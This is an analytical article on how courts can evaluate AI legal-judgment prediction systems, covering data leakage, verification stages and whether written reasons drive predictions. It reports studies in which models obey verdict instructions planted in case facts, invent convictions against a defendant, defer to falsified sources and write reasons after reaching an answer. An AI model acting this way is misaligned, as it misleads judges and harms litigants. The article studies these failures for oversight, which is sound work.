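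The task is much simpler than VERDICT's because the program only has to predict whether the court supported or rejected the plaintiff's claim. Shi and colleagues do not report how many claims the courts rejected, so readers cannot tell how accurate a program would be if it rejected them all. One hint is that a small model in their results had an accuracy of 61.59% but an F1 of only 21.05%, which usually means that a model gives the same answer nearly every time.

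Their dataset started with 185,495 cases from 1900 to 2023 and ended with 58,130. GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, extracted the facts, the court's reasoning and the result from each judgment. The researchers wanted each description to contain enough information to produce a judgment consistent with the court's, so they had GPT-4 expand it using the court's own reasoning and decision. They prompted GPT-4 to look for, among other things, "Facts supporting final judgment".

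GPT-4 and human reviewers then screened the descriptions and revised or removed any that could give away the outcome. The paper calls the reviewers legal experts, although it also says all annotators were law undergraduates. This screening can catch a sentence like "the claim therefore fails", but it is much less likely to catch a one-sided choice of facts, because each fact may look neutral on its own.

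In one of their own examples, a liquidator asked a Hong Kong court to cancel a failed shirt company's sale of quota rights for $5,500, when two experts had valued the rights at $50,000 to $55,000. On those facts, the liquidator seems to have a strong case. But the description given to the model also includes the statement that prices fluctuated so much that hindsight could not be a guide to the price. That statement appears almost word for word in the court's list of reasons for refusing to cancel the sale, so the model receives the court's answer to the liquidator's best argument, labelled as a fact.

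The 80.27% accuracy therefore measures how often LegalReasoner reproduces a ruling from a description that GPT-4 expanded with knowledge of that ruling. A court could not supply such a description in a pending case. The improvement over the fine-tuned base model is more informative because both systems received the same descriptions, though some of it could come from LegalReasoner making better use of the clues to the ruling in those descriptions.

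The system could also find a test case's outcome in its case library. Shi and colleagues left appeal judgments out of the test but kept them in the library, which the system searches for precedents. If the loser in a test case had appealed, the search might return the appeal judgment, which would normally mention how the lower court ruled. Shi and colleagues do not describe any step to prevent this. They also do not say that they trained the model on earlier cases and tested it on later ones, so it may have learned from a 2015 judgment before predicting one from 1985. They do not advocate deploying such systems directly in courts.

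### Predicting from the evidence instead

Forecasting means predicting a decision from material that existed before the court made it. Classification means identifying the result of a finished case from text the court wrote after it knew the result. Most of the papers Medvedeva and Mcbride reviewed did not forecast decisions. According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, an earlier study by Medvedeva and others suggested that researchers may know too little about their datasets and may not filter out the verdict adequately. Better filtering alone would not turn classification into forecasting. VERDICT's 2025 cases are new to the model, but their facts still come from finished judgments.

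Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, measured how much difference the judge's version of the facts makes to predictions. Using 657 Chinese civil cases, they asked language models whether the court would fully support, partly support or reject each of the plaintiff's claims. In one case, a landlord sued a restaurant owner for unpaid rent and other charges. The landlord presented evidence that the tenant had not moved out by 7 July 2023, while the tenant presented evidence of moving out on 31 May. The court had to settle the move-out date before it could work out the rent. A model that reads the court's facts is given that date instead of having to choose one from the evidence.

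GPT-4o (a later OpenAI model) predicted 55.77% of the outcomes correctly when given the court's facts and 50.67% when given only the claims and the evidence. It reached 51.47% when it first predicted the facts and then used them along with the evidence, so this extra step recovered little of the loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern, scoring 56.44%, 50.80% and 52.58% in the same three conditions. A program that always predicted full support would have scored 38.7%, the share of claims that courts fully supported. GPT-4o's lead over such a program fell from about 17 points to 12 without the court's facts.

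Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher. The loss from working without the judge's facts may be larger in practice than in this test, because Liu and colleagues took their lists of evidence from the judgments too, and legal experts had removed cases with vague descriptions of the evidence. A real file would contain the documents themselves, including some that no judgment would mention. The five-point loss was measured on civil claims, so it cannot simply be subtracted from VERDICT's accuracy on criminal charges.

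How far these results apply depends on how a court uses the tool. If the court wants statistics on closed cases, it will give the tool finished judgments, as the researchers did, and their results are a reasonable starting point. If the tool checks a decision afterwards, its input will be similar as long as the judge has already written up the facts. But a tool that suggests an outcome before the hearing would have to rely on an indictment or the parties' evidence, and neither VERDICT's 90.56% nor LegalReasoner's 80.27% shows how well it would do with those.

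### Questions to ask about a vendor's figure

*Promises and pitfalls* argues that the difficulty of evaluating these systems should limit where and how people use them. A court can start by asking the vendor these questions.

- Who wrote the descriptions of the facts, and did they know the result? If the descriptions came from judgments, the court should ask for a new test on the kind of document it would actually give the tool. The vendor should save those documents before the judge decides.
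- Which cases did the vendor leave out? Rare charges, new offences and cases with several defendants often disappear at this stage. Kang and colleagues, who trained on single-defendant cases, found that their system did worse when it had to work out each defendant's part in a crime.
- What counted as a match? Shi and colleagues accepted a predicted fine if it had the right order of magnitude, so a prediction of $9,000 could pass for a fine of $2,000. Liu and colleagues' landlord claimed about 142,000 yuan and won about 36,000, and a yes-or-no score would have to call that either a win or a loss.
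- How would a program do if it always gave the commonest answer? The vendor only has to count the answers in its own test set.
- What are the results for each charge and each range of sentences, and how many cases does each rest on? A court that mostly hears fraud has little use for an average dominated by drunk driving.
- Did the vendor test on later cases than it trained on, and did it look for duplicates? Kang and colleagues compared their training cases with two outside test sets and found 41 near-duplicates, which they removed. That was less than 0.02% of the training data, but without the search they could not have known.
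- Has anyone checked who was right when the tool and the court disagreed? Lawyers could compare the two answers without knowing which was the court's. They should also review some cases in which the tool and the court agreed, because a mistake that both made would never appear among the disagreements.

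## Examining the verification stages

If a court finds a tool's error rate too high, the vendor may respond that the tool checks its own work. A verification stage is any step in which a model or program checks a draft or a reasoning step before the system issues its prediction. Such a stage can catch errors, but "verified" can describe very different procedures. The value of the stage depends on what the system checks, what does the checking, and what it compares the draft with. In VERDICT, one language model reviews another's draft. LegalReasoner uses a model trained to score each step of an argument. LexGuard, a system for Chinese criminal cases, turns statutes into logical rules and runs them through a solver.

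### VERDICT's supervisor

In VERDICT, the clerk model lists the facts without naming an article or a charge, and the assistant model ranks possible articles without explaining the ranking. The drafting model then chooses one article and briefly explains how the facts match the elements of the offence. The draft then goes to the supervisor. In the barbecue-stall case, the supervisor rejected a draft under Article 234 (intentional injury), and the system switched to Article 293 (picking quarrels).

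The supervisor model received the original facts, the draft, the retrieved articles and material from earlier cases, including a rule that Liao and colleagues summarise as "Public Place + Venting Anger → Art. 293". The supervisor's comment on the draft ended with an instruction to apply Article 293.

The rule that decided this case is a language model's summary of earlier cases, not the text of the Criminal Law. If the summary is too broad, the supervisor may reject correct drafts for the same reason it rejected this one. Suppose two colleagues argue over a debt at the same stall and one injures the other. The place is public and the attacker is angry, but the quarrel is personal. The supervisor might distinguish this case, but otherwise it would direct the drafter to the wrong article.

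The supervisor's comment also gave the drafter the answer, so a second draft that follows it is no longer an independent opinion. The same model that wrote the comment then reviews that draft.

A draft can also reach the final model without the supervisor's approval, because the system allows at most three rounds of revision and then sends the latest draft on regardless. Liao and colleagues call the draft "verified" in either case and do not report how many drafts went forward unapproved. Unless the record shows how the revision ended, a judge cannot tell an approved draft from a rejected one, and the rejected one probably needs the judge's attention most.

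The record also doesn't contain the supervisor's analysis. The published prompt includes the instruction "No analysis process needed, just the result", and the model returns only a yes or no on whether the drafter should try again, plus any suggestions. The comment in the barbecue case is informative because it explains a rejection. An approval may come with no comment, so a judge would have no sign that the supervisor had compared the facts with each element of the offence.

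*GRACE* (2026), which describes a set of questions and answers on Canadian law, uses a stricter procedure. Its checking model has to work through the statute before it reads the answer's conclusion. If the question applies the law to facts, the checker also has to reach its own outcome first. It must name a specific defect whenever it gives less than full marks. This order makes it harder for the checker to accept an answer just because it is fluent, and the procedure leaves a record that someone can examine.

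VERDICT's supervisor also checks very little of the final prediction. Under the published prompts, a draft consists of an article number and an explanation, so the supervisor has no charge or prison term to check, although Liao and colleagues describe it as able to reject a draft over sentencing. The final model sets the charge and prison term afterwards and can also change the article. No other model reviews its output, so if VERDICT predicts 30 months for the barbecue assault, that term has not been checked.

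To measure what the panel adds, Liao and colleagues ran the system without it. That version matched the court's article in 87.32% of the 2025 cases, against 90.56% for the full system, so the panel produced a net gain of about 32 correct answers per 1,000 cases. It might have corrected 32 wrong answers and introduced no errors, or corrected 80 and made 48 correct answers wrong, and a court would want to know which.

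The test removed the whole panel, so it does not show how much the supervisor contributed. The largest gain was in prison-term bands, where accuracy rose from 39.50% to 45.68% with the panel, although the supervisor does not check prison terms. Choosing better articles would help predict the terms, but this gain is nearly twice the gain on articles, so other parts of the panel probably account for much of it. The gain also seems to come mostly from common bands, because macro-F1 for prison terms was slightly higher without the panel (30.15% against 29.32%).

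Another version kept the panel but without its memory of earlier cases, and scored 86.55% on articles, slightly below the version with no panel. The supervisor's usefulness may therefore depend heavily on what it can look up. The most direct test would be to switch off only the supervisor and count how many answers got better and how many got worse.

### LegalReasoner's process verifier

LegalReasoner checks its argument while generating it. It identifies the points in dispute and reasons about them one step at a time, and a process verifier scores each step. If a step scores below 0.5, the system classifies the error and tries to correct it.

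Shi and colleagues trained the verifier on steps that each had three scores. GPT-4 gave two of them after comparing the step with the facts, the court's reasoning and the judgment. The correctness score reflects whether the step fits the facts and follows legal logic, and the progress score reflects whether it moves the argument towards the judgment. The third score, called potential, comes from an experiment in which a model starts from the step and completes the reasoning N times:

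potential = (completions that reach the court's decision) / N

Suppose a step scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.8 for progress, and 6 of 8 completions reach the court's result, giving it a potential of 0.75. The overall score is the lowest of the three, so the step passes with 0.75. If only 3 of the 8 completions had done so, the potential would be 0.375 and the step would count as an error. Shi and colleagues take the minimum because the average would still have been about 0.69, enough to pass.

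Nobody can do this calculation in a pending case because there is no decision yet to compare the completions with. The verifier instead estimates the score from the text, based on what high-scoring steps looked like in finished cases.

Potential rewards steps that lead to the recorded outcome, so a legally sound step can score low. In the shirt-quota case, a model might write that the company sold its quota rights for about a tenth of what two experts thought they were worth, which suggests a gross undervalue. This is a fair point that a judge would want answered, but most completions that start from it would probably favour the liquidator, who lost. The step would then get a low potential score, and the verifier would learn to treat it as an error.

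The step would still fail with a high correctness score, because only the lowest score counts. The other two scores are also biased towards the recorded result, since GPT-4 could see the judgment when it assigned them. If the court was wrong, a sound argument against its decision could fail on all three.

An empty step can also have high potential. If courts reject most claims of a certain kind, a model may reach the right result in 6 of 8 attempts without any reasoning. A step that only restates the claim would then also have a potential of 0.75. The progress score should catch the most obvious of these steps, but a better measure of potential would compare completions with and without the step.

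The outcome is still useful evidence about a step. If courts usually decide correctly, the steps that lead to their decisions will usually be sound. Shi and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, and the verifier agreed with their labels 85.7% of the time. Leaving out potential reduced agreement to 78.3%, a larger drop than leaving out correctness or progress.

That 85.7% probably overstates how well the verifier would do in court. The 160 steps came from the training set, so new cases could be harder. Errors also add up over a long argument. A verifier with an independent 85.7% chance of judging each step correctly would get all the steps of an eight-step argument right only 29% of the time. The figure also combines two different mistakes, passing a bad step and flagging a good one.

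When a step fails, the system assigns it to one of eight error types, which Shi and colleagues defined with guidance from legal experts. Each type has its own correction. The last column of the table shows agreement with Hong Kong courts when the researchers switched off only that type's correction. With all eight corrections on, agreement was 80.27%.

| Error | Correction | Agreement without it |
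|---|---|---|
| Misapplied legal principle | Retrieve statutes and precedents and check each legal element against them | 77.15% |
| Key dispute left out | List every dispute in the case and address the missing ones | 78.32% |
| Biased sentence | Compare similar cases and guidelines, and weigh aggravating and mitigating factors | 78.76% |
| Reasoning that does not fit the facts | Link the step to the facts it relies on and revise it | 78.83% |
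| Flawed chain of evidence | Trace each item of evidence and assess its reliability and its links to the rest | 78.91% |
| Wrong scope of compensation | Split the claim into parts, calculate each with a script and compare similar cases | 79.72% |
| Wrong division of joint liability | Retrieve the liability rules and work out each party's role | 79.84% |
| Unenforceable judgment | Retrieve the enforcement rules and look for a workable alternative | 79.85% |

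The correction for legal principles makes the most difference. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a woman slipped in a Hong Kong railway station and sued the operator. The system's first analysis applied strict liability, under which the operator would be liable even if it had done nothing wrong. The correction step retrieved the Occupiers Liability Ordinance, which requires only reasonable care. The system then took into account the operator's regular inspections, its warning signs and the cleaning done half an hour before the fall, and rejected the claim. A judge can check this correction by reading the ordinance, but has no comparable source to check for a score of 0.75.

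Some of the other corrections have a weaker basis. A script that adds up compensation will get the total right if its inputs are right, but to decide whether a piece of evidence is credible, the system mostly prompts a language model to read the case again.

Removing verification and correction lowered agreement from 80.27% to 74.49%, a loss of about 58 cases in 1,000. Replacing the trained verifier with a language model and a checking prompt still gave 78.12%, so most of the gain did not require a specially trained verifier. In another test, the system generated ten answers for each case and a legal process verifier chose the best. Agreement was only 76.82%, so repairing a bad step seems to help more than choosing among finished answers.

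All these tests used fact descriptions that GPT-4 had expanded, so a step may seem to fit the facts well partly because those facts came from the court's argument.

### LexGuard's solver

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, present a system in which the program that decides whether an article applies is not a language model. LexGuard uses Z3, a solver that takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and works out whether they can all be true together. Each rule has the same form:

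(article conditions) and (clause conditions) ⇒ minimum ≤ prison term ≤ maximum

The article conditions cover who acted, what kind of act it was and what interest it harmed. The clause conditions cover matters such as intent, causation, amounts and exceptions. For trafficking in methamphetamine under Article 347, the encoded rules work like this:

- A large quantity or a severe circumstance leads to 15 years, life imprisonment or death.
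- Between 10 and 50 grams leads to at least seven years.
- Less than 10 grams with a serious circumstance leads to three to seven years.
- Less than 10 grams with no such circumstance leads to no more than three years.

The solver tries the rules in that order and stops at the first one the facts satisfy. For a sale of 2 grams with no serious circumstance, it rejects the first three rules and returns a maximum of three years.

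Language models help write the rules from statutes and judicial interpretations. The developers then check that the rules are well formed, do not contradict one another and give the expected clause in known cases. For each new case, the language model GPT-5.2 reads the description once as prosecutor and once as defence lawyer, extracting facts and proposing articles each time. A further prompt turns the extracted facts into fields, such as "drug quantity: under 10 grams", for the solver to use.

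If the rules and fields are right, the solver guarantees that its conclusion follows from them. It cannot apply a clause whose conditions the fields do not meet, and it cannot skip an exception in the rules. The rules have no field for a defendant's wealth or ethnicity, so neither can affect the solver's own step. But the solver has no access to the events, so if a field is false, it will derive the wrong result even though its logic is valid.

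This happens in Chen and colleagues' worked example. A man named Gong sold 2 grams of methamphetamine for 1,000 yuan. According to the description, police arrested him and he confessed. He had previously been through administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment, neither of which is a criminal sentence. The prosecutor model wrongly described this history as several previous convictions and the arrest as a surrender at a police station. The defence model made both mistakes too.

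The solver then confirmed two articles from these invented facts. Article 65 requires heavier punishment for someone who reoffends within five years of serving a prison sentence, and Article 67 allows leniency for voluntary surrender. Applying Article 65 hurt Gong and applying Article 67 helped him, but the description supports neither. LexGuard's final answer was two years' imprisonment and a fine of 10,000 yuan, which Chen and colleagues present as a legally grounded decision.

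The solver set only a maximum of three years, and a language model chose the two-year term within that range. A term of eight months would have passed the same check. On one dataset, LexGuard's predicted sentences had a typical error of 12.7 months (root-mean-square, which gives large errors extra weight), compared with 14.5 months for GPT-5.2 alone.

The published prompts make invented facts more likely. One includes an instruction to choose "the most reasonable default" when the case gives too little information, so a guess can reach the solver in the same form as a proven fact. The prompt calls for lenient choices about quantity and other matters of severity, but a default about an earlier prison sentence could still count against the defendant. The prompt for selecting the defence's articles contains an instruction to support the prosecution's position. This is probably a mistake, but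 a court should ask whether the tested system used this prompt.

Filling in a field cannot settle every dispute. In the barbecue case, a field for motive might have to be either "venting anger" or "personal grudge", and the lawyers would argue about which. The solver could show that Article 293 follows from "venting anger", but it could not show that this was the man's motive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's mistakes can spread through the system, and that their fixed rules cannot fully capture deliberately ambiguous laws.

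The solver improves the choice of articles. Removing it lowered the F1 score for articles that define offences from 78.96% to 60.97%, below the 69.90% that GPT-5.2 achieved alone. The prosecutor and defence models apparently propose many articles that do not apply, which the solver filters out.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether LexGuard responds to legally relevant changes and ignores irrelevant ones. When they changed a fact so that different articles applied, for example by adding a voluntary surrender, LexGuard returned exactly the right set of articles 77% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2 alone. This is a useful improvement, but LexGuard still missed or wrongly added at least one article in almost a quarter of the changed cases.

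The results for irrelevant changes are much worse. The researchers added text such as a fabricated legal authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict, which a dishonest party could also slip into a filing. About half of LexGuard's initially correct answers became wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5.2 alone. LexGuard returned the same articles before and after the addition in only 26% of cases, and GPT-5.2 did in 6%. The solver's rules have no way to use irrelevant text, so the text probably causes the errors earlier, when the language model extracts facts and proposes articles.

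Even these results are uncertain, because the overall figures and the breakdown by type of attack cannot describe the same cases. LexGuard was right both before and after the addition in 15.7% of cases. If about half of its correct answers stayed correct, it must have been right in about 31% of cases before the addition. But the breakdown puts its initial accuracy at between 5% and 11%. Each group in the breakdown contains only 30 to 38 pairs of cases, so LexGuard initially got just two to four right in each. A court would need the developers to explain the discrepancy.

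### What lawyers find when they grade the reasoning

A system can reach the recorded result through a bad argument, so someone also has to read the arguments. In *CourtReasoner*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) had experienced American lawyers and paralegals do this. The researchers took 50 court opinions, gave AI systems the facts, a legal question and the side to argue for, and had each system write the reasoning section of the judgment. The graders checked whether each cited case was relevant, whether the system had correctly identified the conditions of the cited rule, and whether the conclusion followed from the law and the facts.

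More than 60% of the outputs contained invalid arguments, and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. These were 2025 systems, and most of the tasks were deliberately hard. In some tasks, the researchers deleted an important fact so that the system could not copy the published opinion. Newer systems working on ordinary cases would probably do better.

A more lasting concern is that GPT-4o's research mode argued better for the side that had won in court. Its arguments for that side scored an average of 3.08 out of 4 for validity, compared with 2.25 for the losing side. Some of this gap is natural, because the losing side may have had the weaker case, but Han and colleagues found the weakness even where the opposite position was legally defensible. A supervisor model with the same weakness would be poor at identifying what the losing party could argue against a draft.

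The graders had found that the systems could generally produce a coherent analysis, so they did not score coherence. Many of these coherent analyses still contained invalid arguments. For a judge, coherence is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning trace is legally sound.

Expert graders sometimes disagree with each other. Two graders agreed on whether an argument was valid for between 67% and 89% of the outputs, depending on the system and the task. They generally agreed more often on whether the system had identified a rule's conditions. A court that uses lawyers to test a verification stage should have at least two of them grade each argument, because some of the stage's apparent errors will be points on which lawyers disagree.

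Lee, On and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, gave graders a more definite task by breaking Korean judgments down into issues and recording the court's conclusion on each. In one case, an insurer's duty to pay depended on whether a death was accidental, which depended on whether the deceased had choked on a rice cake. Graders marked whether a model's reasoning covered each issue and reached the same conclusion as the court.

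Two groups of licensed lawyers graded 44 answers this way, and their agreement was 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The GPT and Gemini models did the same grading, but their agreement with the lawyers was only 0.62 to 0.74. The lawyers' agreement was high partly because recognising the court's conclusion in a text is easier than deciding whether an argument is valid.

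The model graders were also more lenient than the lawyers, and larger models tended to be more lenient than smaller ones. Being too lenient is usually a worse fault in a verification stage than being too strict, because it lets bad drafts through as approved instead of sending good ones back for another round. Lee and colleagues' results mean a court cannot assume that a larger supervisor model will be stricter.

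Vendors may offer a simpler safeguard, a program that confirms every cited authority exists. This is worth having, but a real authority can still be irrelevant to the point. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tested a language model that lists the legal provisions relevant to each issue in a judgment. After a filter removed invented citations, the annotators still considered about 28% of the remaining citations irrelevant to the issue, although most of them did appear in the judgment. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 46%. Checking quotations has the same limit. As *GRACE* notes, matching the words shows that a quotation is real, but not that the reasoning built on it is sound.

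### Whether the checker shares the drafter's errors

Suppose a drafter and a checker would each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about 10 cases, and the checker could catch the other 90 bad drafts. But if they are wrong about the same 100 cases in the same way, the checker will catch none of them, even though it is 90% accurate. A checker's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the protection it gives, and the court needs to know what share of the wrong drafts the checker passes.

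LegalReasoner's reasoner and verifier are likely to make some of the same errors, partly because their training overlaps. Both started as the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, and Shi and colleagues trained them further on the same collection of cases. If the original model had learned a wrong reading of a Hong Kong ordinance, the reasoner may misapply the ordinance and the verifier may not flag the mistake.

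Verification and correction still raised agreement with the courts by almost six points, despite the models' common origin. Checking one step for a mistake is a different task from writing the whole argument, and the correction can add a statute that the reasoner had not considered. But these tests cannot reveal errors that both models learned from the courts.

VERDICT does better on this point because its drafter and supervisor come from different model families, Qwen and DeepSeek. But the DeepSeek model also acts as the clerk, the assistant and the final judge. If it leaves the right article off the assistant's list, the drafter works from an incomplete list, and the same DeepSeek model then reviews the draft using that list. The supervisor also reads the original facts, so it could notice the omission, but it would be correcting its own earlier choice.

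Even unrelated models can make the same mistake if they read the same faulty source. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,127 questions about how European Union legal acts affect one another, such as whether one repeals another. They gave models reference texts with misleading changes to details such as dates and scope. The prompt allowed the models to disregard anything that seemed misleading, but they still tended to rely on false material that looked authoritative, and larger models did so more. If VERDICT's search returned a faulty text, the drafter and the supervisor would both receive it, so choosing models from different companies might not help much.

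Giving one model opposing roles doesn't guarantee independence either. In LexGuard's drug case, the model playing the defence lawyer invented previous convictions for its own client. A human defence lawyer would be very unlikely to do that, and would probably object at once if the prosecutor did. This is a single example, but Chen and colleagues chose it to show how their system works.

A checker is more likely to catch the drafter's errors if it has a different source of information. It could take the statute directly from an official database rather than from the drafter's search, and it could compare each extracted fact with the original file. In Gong's case, searching the file for the date and court of each supposed conviction would have found nothing, which would have exposed an error that two model roles and a solver missed.

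A court could test the checker by giving it 150 sound drafts mixed with 150 flawed ones: 50 with the wrong article, 50 with an invented fact, and 50 with the right article but a bad argument. If the checker passed 5 of the drafts with wrong articles but 40 of those with invented facts, the court would know that its approval was some evidence that a draft cited the right article, but almost none that its facts were real. The court could also count the sound drafts the checker rejected to see how much unnecessary work it created.

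At least some of the bad drafts should contain mistakes the drafter made in earlier cases. Lawyers who plant errors will tend to choose ones they can recognise, such as citing a theft article in an assault case. The drafter's real mistakes are more likely to also look right to a similar model.

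## Testing whether the written reasons drove the prediction

Verification stages can find bad law and invented facts, but they do not test whether the written reasons led to the prediction. A model may reach an answer first and then write an argument for it that passes every check.

A sample output printed by Kang and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether a written reason drove the prediction. A man pushed his neighbour in a quarrel over drainage pipes, and the neighbour fell and broke his leg. The trace cites Article 234 (intentional injury), classes the injury as minor and starts from a term of about a year. It then gives voluntary surrender as the reason for reducing the term to 10 months. Neither the printed facts nor the trace's own list of key facts mentions a surrender. The model may have invented the surrender and then shortened the term because of it. Or it may already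 have been going to predict 10 months, and added the surrender only to explain the reduction. The text would be the same in either case, and also if the man really had surrendered.

Researchers have sometimes found a model working backwards from an answer it was given. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Lindsey and others gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. An analysis of its internal calculations showed that it had started from the hint and produced an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead to 4.

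Whether the written reasons drove the prediction matters more to a reviewing court than how fluent they are, because refuting a reason undermines the prediction only if the prediction depended on it. If the defence shows that the injury grade in the drainage case was wrong, the judge cannot tell from the reasoning trace, however fluent, whether the prediction of 10 months still holds.

### Swapping the legal authority

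In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on the law cited in its trace. They kept the facts of each case the same and replaced the legal authority with an unrelated one.

In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. One prompt asks the model whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The other gives the same facts but asks about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Both prompts tell the model to reason step by step and name the authority it relies on. The model should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

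Sadhu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models (their parameters are free for anyone to download), with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 30 cases for each comparison. Three of their four tasks followed this pattern. In the fourth, the model chose which of five holdings belonged in a passage from an American judgment, and the researchers replaced the name of the case cited there with "Doe v. Roe". The table gives the range from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

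| Task | What changed | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, cases where it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights violations | Article 8 became Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| Topic of a US Supreme Court opinion | Criminal procedure became economic activity | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Duties in a confidentiality agreement | Notice of compelled disclosure became a ban on solicitation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
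| Holding of an American case | The cited case became "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% | Not applicable |

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, so a judge who saw the right article in a trace would learn very little about whether the verdict depended on it.

The last column is the fairest measure because it covers only cases in which the two correct answers differ. In the full sample, an unchanged verdict is often correct, because a state may have violated neither article. The last column includes fewer models, and on human rights, even the best of them kept the same verdict in almost half of the cases.

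If a model gives the same verdict under both articles when the answers should differ, one of its verdicts is wrong. The test therefore counts ordinary legal mistakes along with cases where the model ignored the article. For example, a model might apply Article 3 and wrongly conclude that reading someone's letters is inhuman treatment. It would fail the test even though it had used Article 3 in its reasoning. A court has good reason to distrust the tool either way, but the figures do not show how often each problem occurred.

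The 0% for American holdings is the weakest evidence, although it looks the most damning, because only the name of the cited case changed while the surrounding passage and the five choices stayed the same. A good lawyer could pick the same holding with the name blacked out. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may have been redundant.

The other figures are rough too. With 30 cases, one model's 33.3% on human rights could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of the human rights verdicts, so some of the changes in the table probably come from instability rather than the new article.

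Sadhu and colleagues also tried a placeholder authority with no legal standing, which changed between 10% and 52% of the human rights verdicts. This result is hard to interpret, though they treat it as a measure of general instability. Nobody can violate an article that does not exist, so a model that relied on the placeholder would be right to switch to "no violation" in every case with a real violation. Those cases make up half of a balanced sample.

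Neither size nor legal training clearly solved the problem. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its verdict in 40.0% of all the human rights cases, well within the range of the smaller models, although it had the highest figure on Supreme Court topics. A model trained for legal reasoning changed 33.3% of its verdicts on the human rights cases and 70.0% on the Supreme Court topics, but Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from incomplete public files. The strongest current models might do better, so these figures may not apply to them. The figures are still relevant to a court because developers build legal tools on small models, such as VERDICT's drafting model, which has 7 billion parameters.

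In a separate test, the models usually followed an instruction planted in the case facts to return a particular verdict, so written reasoning that cites the right article of law does not protect against tampering.

### When the model settled on its verdict

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find where in the trace each model settled on its verdict. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers that changes as it writes. At the end of each sentence, the researchers converted this state into the words the model was most likely to produce, and counted a verdict as ahead only if its score was at least 1.5 times the runner-up's.

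The commitment point is the first sentence after which the leading verdict stays the same. Suppose the readings after each of six sentences are "no", unclear, "yes", "yes", "yes" and "yes". The commitment point is the third sentence, and the last three sentences did not change the leading verdict.

In the human rights cases, no model committed to a prediction before naming the authority. The researchers could hardly have found anything else, because the prompt required the models to name it, they usually did so in their first sentence, and the first reading was taken only at the end of that sentence.

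They then checked whether the trace named the authority again at or after the commitment point. Depending on the model, 20% to 70% of traces did so on human rights, and 0% to 100% on Supreme Court topics. The models that repeated the authority most often were not reliably the ones whose verdicts responded to a swap. A model can also use an authority without naming it again.

Sadhu and colleagues hypothesize that the models name the authority as a formality and then decide mostly from the facts, but the tracking does not establish this. A more direct test, which they did not run, would be to replace the part of the internal state that represents Article 8 and see whether the verdict changes. For now, the swaps are better evidence than the tracking because they show what happens to the verdict.

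### Training a model to reason in order

Developers can try to train a model to give faithful reasons. Kang and colleagues designed their training method, Juris Policy Optimization (JPO), so that the model writes its reasoning in the order a criminal court is supposed to follow. In each trace, the model extracts the facts, analyses the statute, determines the charge and then predicts the sentence.

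Training has two stages. A larger "teacher" model writes sample traces, and the smaller model learns to imitate them. The smaller model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores its answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score has three parts:

reward = 0.75 × legal accuracy + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

Legal accuracy covers the output format and agreement with the court's article, charge and prison term. Structure measures whether all four parts of the trace are present and long enough. Consistency is the average of three scores. The first uses a simple statistical model to estimate how well the facts support the predicted article. The second uses a table to check whether that article goes with the predicted charge. The third measures how typical the predicted term is for that charge.

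None of this assesses the argument itself. The program calculates consistency from the facts and the final answer, without using the reasoning in between. Two traces with the same final answer and four sufficiently long parts would receive the same reward, even if one was a careful argument and the other was padding. A trace could also earn full marks if the model chose the answer first and then wrote reasons to fit it. The score for typical terms also discourages unusual sentences, including lenient ones that the circumstances justify.

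Kang and colleagues call these measures proxies and do not claim that they fully capture legal reasoning. Three legal experts rated the traces in a blind study of 800 cases. The automatic consistency scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.64 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. The experts judged whether the reasoning was good, so their ratings do not show whether it produced the answer.

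A more basic problem with the sample traces was that the teacher saw the court's judgment while writing them. In early experiments without a fixed order, it started from the judgment and explained backwards. Kang and colleagues then required it to go through the four steps in order. But their published prompt still supplies the judgment and asks for a process that leads to it, and they acknowledge that the teacher's explanations may still be after-the-fact justifications.

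### One decisive fact at a time

Kang and colleagues ran a counterfactual test to find out whether the trained model responds to the facts that matter. Their legal collaborators took 500 cases and edited one fact in each, such as the injury grade, drug quantity or amount of money, so that the outcome should change. The model succeeded on a case if its predicted article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires.

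| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Changed as expected |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 43% |
| After imitating the teacher's traces | 61% |
| After the full JPO training | 83% |
| After the full JPO training, with traces from the answer-first teacher | 60% |

The models in the last two rows had the same reinforcement learning and differed only in the traces they had first imitated. Their scores for predicting prison terms were close, at 0.551 with the ordered traces and 0.522 with the answer-first ones, but their scores on the edited cases were 23 points apart. A court therefore cannot infer from a tool's accuracy on ordinary cases how well it responds to a decisive fact.

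Even the best version failed in about 85 of the 500 cases, although a prediction only had to move in the expected direction to pass. For example, if an editor changed the neighbour's broken leg from a minor injury to a serious one, Article 234 would set a range of three to ten years. A predicted term that rose from 10 months to 11 would pass, even though it would still be more than two years below the minimum.

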